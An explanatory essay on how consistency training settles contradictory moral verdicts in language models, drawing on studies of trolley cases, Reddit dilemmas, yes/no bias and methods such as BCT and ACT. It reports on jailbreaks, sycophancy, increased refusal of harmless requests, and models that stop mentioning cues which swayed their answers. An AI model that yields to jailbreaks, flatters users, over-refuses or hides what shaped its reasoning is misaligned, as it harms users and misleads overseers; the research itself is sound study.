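# Which way consistency training resolves contradictions in model moral judgments

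## Contradictory moral verdicts and what consistency training does with them

A large language model can give opposite answers to what looks like the same moral question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) includes a dilemma from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole in which a man's girlfriend, who tends to suffer severe anxiety after caffeine, asks him for an Earl Grey tea. He asks whether she is sure and tries to steer her away from it, which upsets her. His post ends by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered that no one was at fault. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the model put the man at fault and called him paternalistic. Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 switched in the same direction.

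Consistency training is any training that rewards a model for agreeing with itself across wordings, repeated samples or related cases, without using correct answers from outside. In the tea case, it has to change at least one of the two verdicts. The model could learn to blame the man in both wordings or in neither, and both results would be equally consistent. Africa and Mani (2026) point out in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that these methods are attractive because they need few human-written answers. They also warn that a consistent model isn't necessarily correct, since it can be consistently helpful or consistently sycophantic (always ready to agree with the user).

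### Three kinds of contradiction

The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers have no agreed definition of consistency. For moral verdicts, it helps to distinguish contradictions between two wordings of the same case, between two cases that are supposed to be alike, and between a principle and a case.

A model should give the same verdict on two texts that mean the same thing, even if they differ in vocabulary, narrator, order of options or form of question. In one of the cleanest tests, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten recent models "Do you APPROVE" of a course of action in a dilemma, and separately "Do you OPPOSE" it, with the rest of the text unchanged. Models often answered yes to both or no to both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, leaned heavily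 towards "no". Huang traced this to the word itself and its place among the printed options, and found no sign of a general tendency to reject proposals. The double "no" answers are hard to explain as neutrality, because when models stated a decision in their own words, they committed to one course of action in 97.5% of their responses.

Changing the option labels can also reverse a model's moral verdicts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, asked Llama 2, an older model from Meta, which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed nearly all of the model's apparent preferences. With the new labels, it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no usable answer, regardless of which group "(B)" represented.

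Some rewordings change the case being judged, though. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) contains a sentence about a person who cuts off a village elder's beard to shame him. With one letter changed, the person does it to shave him, which is a different act and deserves a different verdict. Another pair in the study describes someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, and someone who always pays off debts before buying food for their children. Human participants' average morality rating fell from 2.56 for the first sentence to −0.32 for the second. GPT-4o-mini's rating should also have changed, but it stayed nearly the same, going from 3.70 to 3.81.

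The tea case is less clear-cut than it looks for the same reason. The new closing sentence adds no event, but it reveals something about the man's attitude, which a reader could treat as evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing a verdict after this kind of edit may be a reasonable response to new information, and that even their rewrites from first to third person may subtly change who seems responsible. Calling verdicts on two wordings contradictory therefore assumes that both texts describe the same case.

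The assumption becomes much larger when the cases openly differ. In the trolley problem, the standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. People are less willing to push the man than to pull the lever, and *A moral Turing test* reports the same difference in two older OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family.

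"Diverting the trolley is permissible" and "pushing the man is wrong" are claims about different acts, so both can be true. They conflict only if we add a principle that treats the acts as alike, e.g. that only the number of deaths matters. Someone who thinks it is worse to use a person's body as a means of rescue than to kill him as a side effect will reject that principle and see no contradiction.

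Moral philosophers do commonly require consistency of a general sort. Universalizability is the demand that whoever judges an act right in one situation judge it right in every relevantly similar one, and Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, count it among the core requirements of rational ethical thinking. But the demand leaves open which similarities are relevant. The same gap sits inside the term "norm inconsistency", which Novikova and colleagues list in their survey for models that apply different norms in similar situations. Until some principle fixes what counts as similar, there is nothing for the charge to rest on. (Some differences in verdict may also be justified even where nobody has yet managed to state the reason.)

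A model may state that it is always permissible to kill one person to save five, and then judge it wrong to push one person off a footbridge to save five. Nokhiz and colleagues observe that a model can state a moral principle and still violate it when someone rephrases the scenario. To look for such failures, they had models answer within one school of ethics at a time (deontology, which judges acts by rules; utilitarianism, which judges them by outcomes; or virtue ethics, which looks to character). This matters because a utilitarian answer and a deontological answer ought to differ. They asked three variants of a question about the same scenario, translated each answer into logical statements about what is obligatory or permitted, and compared the answers in pairs.

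### Why logic leaves the choice open

The trolley verdicts and the principle that connects them form an inconsistent triad, a set of three claims of which any two can be true together but not all three:

1. Diverting the trolley with the lever is permissible.
2. Pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong.
3. The two acts are morally alike, so that if one is permissible the other is too.

Claims 1 and 3 imply that pushing is permissible, which contradicts claim 2. Someone who gives up claim 2 accepts pushing. Someone who gives up claim 1 condemns pulling the lever as well. Someone who gives up claim 3 keeps both verdicts but has to explain how the acts differ. All three positions are consistent, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer one.

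This problem is an old one in the study of belief revision. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, imagines a database which holds that all European swans are white, that the bird in the trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is part of Europe. When the bird turns out to be black, at least one of the four entries has to go, but logic alone does not determine which. The choice needs an extralogical criterion, and Gärdenfors mentions two candidates, losing as little information as possible and giving up the least entrenched belief, meaning the one least important to the rest. The swan case is easier in one respect, because the revised database has to accept the new observation of the bird's colour, so only the older entries are in question. In the moral triad, there is no claim that has to be accepted in this way.

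The philosopher John Rawls proposed the idea of reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and verdicts on particular cases until they fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people using this method sometimes revise a principle to suit their verdicts and sometimes "bite the bullet" and change a verdict to keep the principle.

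### How training changes a verdict

A language model's moral judgments take the form of probabilities, not a list of beliefs from which an engineer could delete one. A base model, which has been trained only to predict the text in a very large body of writing, assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. After a description of the footbridge and the words "This act is", it might give 0.56 to "permissible" and 0.44 to "wrong". A verdict is either the more probable answer or a random draw from these probabilities, and with random draws the same model may return different verdicts to the same prompt. Anyone who cannot read the probabilities directly can estimate them by asking the same question many times. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this with fifteen samples for each of 200 dilemmas, and found that rewording most often changed a model's verdict on the dilemmas where its answers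 already varied.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the desired answers more probable. Companies use it to turn a base model into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Oh and Demberg describe that procedure, too, as a change in the model's probability distributions. When fine-tuning makes a model call the push wrong, it moves probability from one answer to another. It may also change the probabilities of answers to questions that were not among the examples, since the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

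In ordinary fine-tuning, a person or some other outside source labels each example with the answer the model should learn to give. Consistency training often uses the model's own answers as labels. The model answers a set of prompts, a rule selects or filters the answers, and developers fine-tune the model on those that remain. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the guidance for this training comes from what the base model had already learned from text. This makes the model's starting dispositions important on moral questions. These dispositions are the probabilities it gives to individual verdicts and to combinations of verdicts before consistency training begins.

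### The general objective

Africa and Mani write the aim of consistency training as one formula. In slightly simplified notation, training tries to make this quantity small:

L = E[ d( f(x, v₁), f(x, v₂) ) ]

Here x is the case, and v₁ and v₂ are either two versions of the prompt, such as two wordings, or two ways of sampling an answer. The function f gives the output that should agree across the two, such as the probability of the verdict "permissible". The distance d measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E averages over cases and pairs of versions.

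Suppose a model gives probability 0.8 to "the man is not at fault" in one wording of the tea case and 0.1 in the other. If the distance is the squared difference, the pair contributes (0.8 − 0.1)² = 0.49. The contribution falls to zero if both probabilities become 0.8, 0.1, 0.45 or any other shared value, so a model that called every act permissible in every wording would score zero.

The squared difference is symmetric, so swapping the two outputs leaves it unchanged. When the probabilities differ by 0.7, its slope is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 with respect to the higher one and −1.4 with respect to the lower one. Training therefore pushes the two towards each other with equal strength, and the formula contains no information about which of them ought to move. In an actual network, one may still move further because the outputs share parameters and some probabilities are easier to shift than others,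 but the developer didn't specify that. Many methods remove the symmetry on purpose. In one that Africa and Mani tested, the designer decides in advance which answer stays by having the model answer a clean prompt first, then training it to repeat that answer on a version containing a biasing cue.

### An example with three cases

A small invented model makes it possible to compare methods on the same contradiction. It judges three cases, each of which kills one person to save five:

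- **Lever:** a bystander diverts the trolley to a track where it kills one person.
- **Trapdoor:** a bystander opens a trapdoor under a man on a footbridge, and he falls into the trolley's path and stops it.
- **Push:** a bystander pushes the man off the footbridge by hand, with the same result.

In the trapdoor and push cases the man's body stops the trolley, while in the lever case his counterpart's death is a side effect. Only the push involves bodily contact. Writing O for permissible and W for wrong, and taking the cases in the order above, the model gives these probabilities to whole patterns of verdicts:

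| Pattern | Lever | Trapdoor | Push | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOO | permissible | permissible | permissible | 0.20 |
| OOW | permissible | permissible | wrong | 0.18 |
| OWO | permissible | wrong | permissible | 0.18 |
| WOO | wrong | permissible | permissible | 0.18 |
| WWW | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.26 |
| OWW, WOW, WWO | | | | 0 |

The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are unrealistic, because a real model would be unlikely to condemn the lever alone as often as the push alone. The lever is permissible in OOO, OOW and OWO, so the probability that it is judged permissible is 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.56. The same sum applies to the trapdoor and the push.

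The three separate figures do not determine the probabilities in the table. If the verdicts were independent, OOO would have probability 0.56³, or about 0.18, and WWW would have 0.44³, or about 0.09, far below the 0.26 it has here. To get the probability of a whole pattern from a real model, one can multiply the probability of the first answer by that of the second with the first answer in context, and so on, as Qiu and colleagues do in their definition of coherence. For OOO, this means multiplying 0.56 for the lever by 0.38/0.56 (about 0.68) for the trapdoor once the lever is judged permissible, and then by 0.20/0.38 (about 0.53) for the push once both others are, which gives 0.20.

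Which patterns are contradictory depends on the principle applied. OOW is consistent under the principle that pushing a man by hand is wrong in a way that dropping him is not. Under the principle that all three acts are alike, only OOO and WWW are consistent, and the mixed patterns have a total probability of 0.54.

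## Where models' moral verdicts conflict, and how often

The most detailed measurements of moral inconsistency come from the Reddit study that contains the tea case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 r/AmItheAsshole posts from January to March 2025, recent enough that the models were less likely to have seen them in training. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or whether the post gave too little information to decide. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the posts in eleven ways, and the four models gave 129,156 judgments on the rewrites. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all kept the central conflict.

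A flip is a verdict that differs from the same model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post. The table shows the share of verdicts that flipped and the share of posts on which a model's verdicts differed across three identical runs.

| Model | Identical prompt | Surface edits | Changed narration | Persuasion cues | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
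| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21.0% | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 11.0% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 19.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 21.0% | 69.0% |
| All | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Surface edits remove a sentence, change a trivial detail or add an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. They flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat as largely noise because the figure for identical prompts is 8.3%. But the 8.3% includes every post on which three runs were not unanimous, while a flip is one verdict that departs from the majority. If a model gives its less usual verdict on a post one time in ten, three runs will fail to be unanimous 27% of the time, but a fourth will depart from the majority of the first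 three only about 12% of the time. Chance alone would therefore flip fewer than 8.3% of verdicts, and the surface edits probably have a small effect of their own. The effect is clearest in GPT-4.1, where the share of verdicts flipped was nearly twice the figure for identical prompts.

Changing the narration flipped 24.3% of verdicts. The rate was 27.3% for the third-person versions, which call the narrator "the main person", and 21.3% for the first-person versions. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person versions only removed the forum's vocabulary, for instance by asking "Am I at fault?" instead of "AITA". Much of the effect attributed to point of view may therefore come from taking the story out of its usual genre, or from the evaluation prompts, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva adapted to each format.

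The persuasion cues add a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Reports that other people blamed the narrator had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Self-defence like that in the tea case raised it by 1.9 points instead of lowering it. Some of these flips may again be reasonable responses to new information.

The last three columns leave the post unchanged but change how the model receives its task. In one, the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict. In another, they moved the instructions to the system message (the standing instructions a developer gives before a conversation). In the third, they sent the post with no instructions and had another model classify the advice that came back. These rates are much higher than the others, but they come from a different sample, which would show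 more flips under any change. It contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, as judged by GPT-4.1, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party. That verdict is by far the most stable, flipping 8.9% of the time under rewriting, compared with 50.6% for "everyone at fault". The 55.0% rate for posts sent without instructions also includes some classification error. When two people sorted 100 of the free-form answers into the five categories, they agreed on only 66.1%, although they agreed on 88.7% when they only had to say whether the answer blamed the narrator.

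### Why other studies find more or less

Other studies report rates of inconsistency from almost zero to well over half, largely because they change different things and their cases differ in difficulty.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports conflict rates at the low end for five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, tested on 100 scenarios. Each model answered every prompt three times in instant mode, with step-by-step reasoning off or minimal, and three times in thinking mode, with more reasoning. On identical prompts, the yes-or-no verdict varied in at most 7 scenarios. Switching modes changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5.

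In Madur's test, models gave paraphrases the same verdict 90% to 100% of the time, but the test had only ten pairs. A model that contradicted itself on a fifth of all paraphrases would still give matching verdicts on nine or ten of ten pairs more than a third of the time. Most of the scenarios were also easy for these models, in that all five gave the same instant-mode verdict on 79 of them. Long Reddit posts with several possible verdicts leave more room for disagreement, and even the four reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested on such posts still flipped 19.4% of their verdicts. Moore and colleagues similarly reported in 2024 that models were fairly consistent overall but less so on controversial topics.

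The driverless-car dilemmas produced far more flips. Oh and Demberg corrected a flaw in how earlier researchers generated the cases, then put them to four open models in sixteen formulations. Changing the option labels to "(A)" and "(B)" altered 53% of the choices made by Llama 2, the weakest model, and 20% of those made by Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest. Even Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all sixteen formulations for only 12.6% of the dilemmas.

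Oh and Demberg compared pairs of groups that differed in a single respect. Llama 3.1 70B changed its choice in about 16% of the comparisons between humans and pets and 22% of those between more and fewer lives, but in 70% of those between men and women. When a model doesn't strongly favor either group, an option label can settle the choice.

Some rewordings change the meaning of the question. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o about the trolley lever 100 times in each of several wordings. It answered yes 14% of the time to "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% of the time to "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" Most of the other answers to the first question were refusals or evasions, and only 17% were a clear no. The two questions differ in meaning because a person can think an act is permissible without advising it. On the footbridge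 case, GPT-4o never said yes in any of the four wordings. Its usual distinction between pulling a lever and pushing a man therefore varied much less with wording than its willingness to give advice about the lever.

Nokhiz and colleagues report the highest headline rate of contradiction, 78%. They gave 36 prompts to three small open models to test consistency within a single school of ethics. The 78% comes from one scenario judged under deontology, where seven of nine pairs of answers were contradictory. In that scenario, someone tells a dying mother with dementia that her late husband is at the grocery store. Across all scenarios and schools, their tables add up to 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or about 18%.

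Even that figure is hard to compare with a flip rate, because the prompts contain arguments for different things. One version of the dementia case includes the objection that the lie violates a universal duty to tell the truth. Another includes the objection that telling the truth would put a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. The question in both is whether "this" is morally correct. In Nokhiz and colleagues' worked example, Llama hedges both answers, and they conflict because they base the rightness of the choice on different considerations. Neither answer condemns a lie that the other approves, so the method detects shifts in the stated reasons as well as opposed verdicts.

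### The lean towards "no"

Some wording changes push models' verdicts in one direction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with human participants in four studies, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The first study compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people on 22 problems, 13 of them moral dilemmas. The models tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "yes" was the equivalent answer. The human participants did not show this tendency. The models showed it again in a second study with rewritten dilemmas and a third with everyday conflicts from Reddit.

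The models also favoured inaction by the agent in the story more strongly than people did. This tendency is distinct from leaning towards the word "no", and the two conflict on questions such as "Should she leave things as they are?", where favouring inaction means answering yes.

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot had both tendencies. Neither the version trained only to predict text nor Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, had them. At least in this family of models, the tendencies seem to have come from the training that made the model an assistant. Consistency training on the chatbot version would therefore begin with a model that already has them.

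Outside moral questions, the evidence for a lean towards "no" is weaker. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause belonged to a given category. In English, asking a yes-or-no question instead of offering two named options increased answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Braun interprets this as a pull towards the word "no", whatever it means. But when the question was "Do you disagree…?", which reverses the meaning of "no", all five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen the equivalent named option. Both yes-or-no forms made the models less willing to accept the description, which fits a reluctance to affirm it better than a pull towards one word. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

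Huang, who traced Claude Sonnet 4.5's double "no" answers to the word itself and its place among the options, also measured the strength of each effect in 1.35 million trials on twenty dilemmas and ten models. Scores run from −1, the strongest possible pull towards "no", to 1, the strongest towards "yes". Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the last option accounted for −0.21. When "no" comes first, the two preferences partly cancel, which implies a score of −0.49.

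Several newer models lean in another direction. With its reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no pull towards "yes" or "no". But when Huang replaced those words with neutral labels, it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, so it tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. It would have ranked among the best models in the study on a test that only compared flipped yes-or-no questions. Claude Opus 5, at its maximum reasoning setting, had only small pulls of every kind.

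### Random and systematic flips

Surface edits to the Reddit posts produced mostly random flips, with roughly as many verdicts moving in each direction. Changing how the model received its task produced more systematic flips, which tended to go in the same direction. Among the flips that changed whether the narrator carried any blame, van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted 1,715 that cleared the narrator and 395 that assigned blame.

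The difference matters for any training method that asks a model the same question many times and treats the most common answer as its view. Suppose the invented model from the trolley example, which gives 0.56 to the verdict that pulling the lever is permissible, also has a bias towards "no" that lowers its probability of saying "yes" by 0.16. Asked "Is it permissible?", it says yes with probability 0.40. The majority answer is then "permissible" 32% of the time with five samples and only about 2% of the time with 101. Taking more samples removes the randomness but not the bias, so the majority answer is almost always that pulling the lever is wrong, even though the model would favour "permissible" without the bias.

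Asking the opposite question, "Is it wrong?", exposes the problem, because the same lean now raises the probability of the permissive verdict to 0.72. The probabilities from the two questions again average 0.56, and the gap of 0.32 between them is twice the lean. Huang uses the same arithmetic to separate a model's judgment of a dilemma from the effect of the question's form.

Whether a flip counts as random also depends on what one averages over. An irrelevant sentence about the weather might consistently push the verdict on a particular post towards blame. Sampling that version repeatedly would preserve the effect, but averaging over many different irrelevant sentences would probably remove it. Neither kind of averaging removes a bias that all the wordings share. To cancel such a bias, someone has to know about it and include wordings in which it favours the opposite verdict.

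An unnoticed bias toward one answer label can look like a moral preference. In the driverless-car data that Oh and Demberg took from an earlier study, choosing "Case 1" meant favouring the larger group about three times as often as choosing "Case 2" did. A model that simply preferred the label "Case 1" would have appeared to favour saving more lives, pets over humans, and the old over the young, because "Case 1" was usually the option that did so.

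Repeated sampling can also miss changes over time. Himmelreich asked the same version of GPT-4o the same lever question on 5 March and 14 March 2026, and the share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%. The rate was stable within each session. He suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters, which work outside the model, but could not rule out other causes. More samples on either day would only have given a more precise estimate of that day's rate.

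## When the designer decides which answer to copy or reward

Developers can choose before training begins which way a model's contradictory verdicts will move. They can treat one version of a prompt as trustworthy and train the model to repeat its answer to that version when it sees the others. They can also reward the model for treating matched prompts alike, and add reward terms that favour one way of doing so.

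### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) copies an answer from one prompt to another. Chua and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested it on newer models at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The designer starts with a clean prompt, which lacks the feature the model should ignore. In Irpan and colleagues' example, the clean prompt is "What is 2+2?" and the model answers "4". The designer then adds a misleading remark that a math expert usually answers 5, and fine-tunes the model to answer "4" to the longer prompt too. The model's answer to the clean prompt is called the reference answer.

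Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, write the loss, the quantity that training makes small, as follows:

L = − Σ log p(y | x)

The reference answer y comes from the model as it was before training. The sum runs over the cued prompts x, and p(y | x) is the current model's probability of answering y to x. For example, a model might clear the man in the tea case with probability 0.8 in the first wording and 0.1 in the second. If the designer calls the first wording clean and the model clears him there, the second wording contributes −log 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss. That contribution falls to 0.2 when the probability reaches 0.8 and to zero when it reaches 1. The loss has no term for the clean wording, so it does not directly constrain the model's answer there. If the designer had called the second wording clean, the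 same formula would most likely have taught the model to blame the man in both.

Irpan and colleagues' own method, activation consistency training (ACT), copies what happens inside the network. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Irpan and colleagues first checked that these numbers carry the effect of a cue. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. The share of questions on which it resisted the suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. ACT trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself, using this loss:

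L = E[ ‖ h(cued prompt) − h₀(clean prompt) ‖² ]

Here h denotes the activations of the model being trained, and h₀ those of the model before training. E averages over layers and over the tokens at the end that both versions of the prompt share. The squared distance is symmetric, like the squared difference in the general objective, but h₀ is fixed, so training can change only the activations on the cued prompt.

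### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on sycophancy and on jailbreaks, with separate training for each. Jailbreaks are additions to a prompt, such as role-play instructions, that get a model to fulfil a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Behaviour | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
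| Resists a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Fulfils harmful requests with a jailbreak (ClearHarm test) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

BCT nearly eliminated the successful jailbreaks, while ACT removed less than a quarter of them. Gemini had little room to improve on sycophancy, but the smaller Gemma 3 4B resisted 74.0% of wrong suggestions after BCT and 73.3% after ACT, up from 62.1% before training.

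The last two rows show that the model also refused more harmless requests after BCT, though the two sets are small, with 86 and 105 requests. For the jailbreak training, the researchers kept only requests that the model refused in the clean version and fulfilled in the jailbroken one, so every reference answer was a refusal. If a designer kept only reference answers that condemn an act, the model might well start condemning acceptable acts too.

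The filtering is also a judgment about which answers are good, and the method depends on that judgment. Irpan and colleagues warn that without filtering, copying could make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani studied models that already misbehave, and copying can make their behavior worse. Copying also passes on whatever developers change elsewhere. If a company revises its guidelines and retrains the model to answer clean prompts differently, new reference answers will follow the new guidelines. Irpan and colleagues count this as an advantage over fixed collections of approved answers, which go out of date.

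### Side effects of copying

A model trained to repeat its uncued answer learns to ignore a cue even when the cue is correct. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two related methods on multiple-choice questions. They tested the models on questions the models got wrong by themselves, adding a hint that named either the correct option or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both far less, and the drop was about as large for correct hints as for wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues also tried using the known correct answers to choose better reference answers for BCT, but this mostly weakened the training's effect on both kinds of hint.

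This matters for moral cases, where an added sentence may be evidence, like the man's self-defence in the tea case. A model trained to repeat the verdict it gave without that sentence would learn to ignore the sentence, and might also ignore an admission of malice in the same place.

The cue's position in the prompt also affects how well the training works. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT and a method that copies attention patterns removed less than a tenth of the influence of wrong hints. A model could therefore pass a consistency test with cues before the question and still change its verdict when the self-defence comes last, as it does in the tea post. BCT worked better on cues at the end when the researchers varied the position during training, but on Llama this halved its effect on cues at the beginning.

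Copied behaviour can also spread to prompts where it does harm. Gemma 3 27B tends to produce distressed-sounding replies after a user has rejected its answers many times. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained the model with BCT, which nearly stopped these replies, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

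### Which version is clean

Gautam and colleagues say a designer can use copying if there is a reference for how the model should behave. In arithmetic, the reference is easy to find, because a sum presented without an expert's opinion is plainly cleaner than the same sum with one. Moral cases often have no version that is plainly cleaner than the others.

A quarrel, for example, can be presented to the model as either person's account or as a third-person report. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that often sided with the narrator, whichever party was telling the story. With such a model, the designer's choice of which account is clean would determine whom the model sides with. A third-person report removes the narrator's voice, but its author still has to decide whose motives to mention.

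Single words raise the same problem. We can say that a bystander who pulls the lever "kills" one person and that a bystander who leaves it alone "lets five people die". Writing "causes the death of" in both places isn't neutral either, because it removes a distinction that many people consider morally important. According to *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), models' moral stances can also depend on whether the question is "should they?" or "should they not?", and neither form is obviously neutral.

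In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) retold dilemmas to emphasise a different value without changing the facts. For example, a post with "harmful ideology" became "unsafe for people" in one retelling and "a contested idea raising an open debate" in another. The original wording is not neutral either, since it already calls the ideology harmful. On moral dilemmas, such retellings changed 33% to 43% of the choices made by three small models, compared with 12% to 14% for plain paraphrases. Hwang and colleagues wrote the retellings to favour the option that the model had rejected, so ordinary variation in wording would probably change fewer choices.

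Imran and colleagues offer a method that can do without a clean version. They had found that BCT makes models mention a cue much less often even when the cue has changed their answer, because BCT copies the whole response, including the explanation. Their alternative, rate matching consistency training, looks only at how often the model gives a certain kind of answer to each version. It rewards answers that bring this rate closer to a target:

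r = −(p_x − p_ref) × (T − p_x)

Here p_x is the rate on version x and p_ref is the target. T is 1 if the answer is of the chosen kind and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model clears the man in 10% of its answers to one wording of the tea case and the target is 80%. An answer that clears him then gets a reward of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and one that blames him gets 0.7 × (−0.1) = −0.07. The reward doesn't penalize an explanation for mentioning the cue.

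In all of Imran and colleagues' experiments, the target came from a single clean version, but it could also be the mean or the minimum of the rates on several versions. Suppose a model clears the man 80% of the time on one wording and 10% on another. The mean is 45%, so each answer would be close to a coin toss, and the verdicts on the two wordings would still differ about half the time. If the designer uses the minimum, the result depends on which verdict is counted. Counting answers that clear the man gives a target of 10%. Counting answers that blame him gives rates of 20% and 90%, so the minimum is 20% and training aims for a model that clears him 80% of the time.

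### The lever or the push as the reference

To use copying on the three trolley cases, a designer first has to treat the lever, the trapdoor and the push as versions of one case, which assumes that they are morally alike. The designer then chooses which answer to use as the reference, and that choice determines which judgment the model learns, even when the model, the loss and the principle stay the same. In Himmelreich's test, for instance, GPT-4o nearly always called pulling the lever permissible but never approved of the push. Copying the lever answer to the push would teach such a model to approve of pushing a man to his death, while copying the push answer to the lever would teach it to condemn diverting the trolley.

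The invented model has weaker views, so it matters how the designer collects the reference answers. The model calls the push wrong with probability 0.44. If the designer asks about the push once and gets that answer, training moves the model's answers on the lever and the trapdoor to "wrong". The result is WWW if the answer on the push also becomes "wrong". That isn't certain, because the loss doesn't cover the reference case. If the designer instead asks once about the lever and gets "permissible", which has probability 0.56, training leads towards OOO.

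If the designer instead asks many times and copies every answer, the loss is lowest when the other cases have the same probabilities as the reference case. In the invented model they already do, since each act is judged permissible with probability 0.56. Training changes nothing, and the mixed patterns keep their total probability of 0.54. Rate matching would have no effect for the same reason. Equal rates don't guarantee that the verdicts agree on any one occasion. To get agreement, the designer could discard some of the reference answers, much as Irpan and colleagues discarded unsafe ones, but keeping only the answers that call the push wrong means choosing WWW.

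### Rewarding equal treatment of matched prompts

A designer can also reward a model for handling comparable prompts in comparable ways. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for political topics in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They observed that language models treat left-wing and right-wing counterparts differently without openly taking sides. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of the harms of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, instead offering a more guarded critique that blamed extremist movements and certain interpretations.

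The test pairs 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as Islam with Christianity, affirmative action with meritocracy, and pro-choice with pro-life. It has 1,000 pairs of requests, each asking the model to do the same thing for both subjects, such as argue that each is good or that each is wrong. Like the principle that the trolley cases are alike, the pairing supplies the assumption that the two subjects should be treated the same way. Someone who doesn't regard affirmative action and meritocracy as counterparts has no reason to object if a model treats them differently.

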